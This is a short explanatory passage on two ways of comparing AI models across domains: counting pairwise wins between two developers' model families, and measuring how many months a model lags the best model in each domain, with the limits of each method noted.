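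The same count works for families of AI models. Suppose a developer and its rival each have five models, which makes 25 pairs with one model from each. If the developer's model wins 18 pairs in coding and 8 in mathematics, its advantage is greater in coding by this measure, and no rescaling of either domain changes the counts. Once a developer wins all 25 pairs, however, it can pull further ahead without changing the count. The count also depends on which models are included, so a developer could shift it by releasing many similar versions.

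A model's skill in different domains can also be compared by how many months it lags behind the best models in each. Suppose a new model matches the best coding model of five months ago and the best mathematics model of two months ago. Rescaling either domain's scores doesn't change these lags, because it doesn't change which models are equal. But a month represents more progress in a fast-moving domain than in a slow one, and a model that leads in both domains has no lags to compare.
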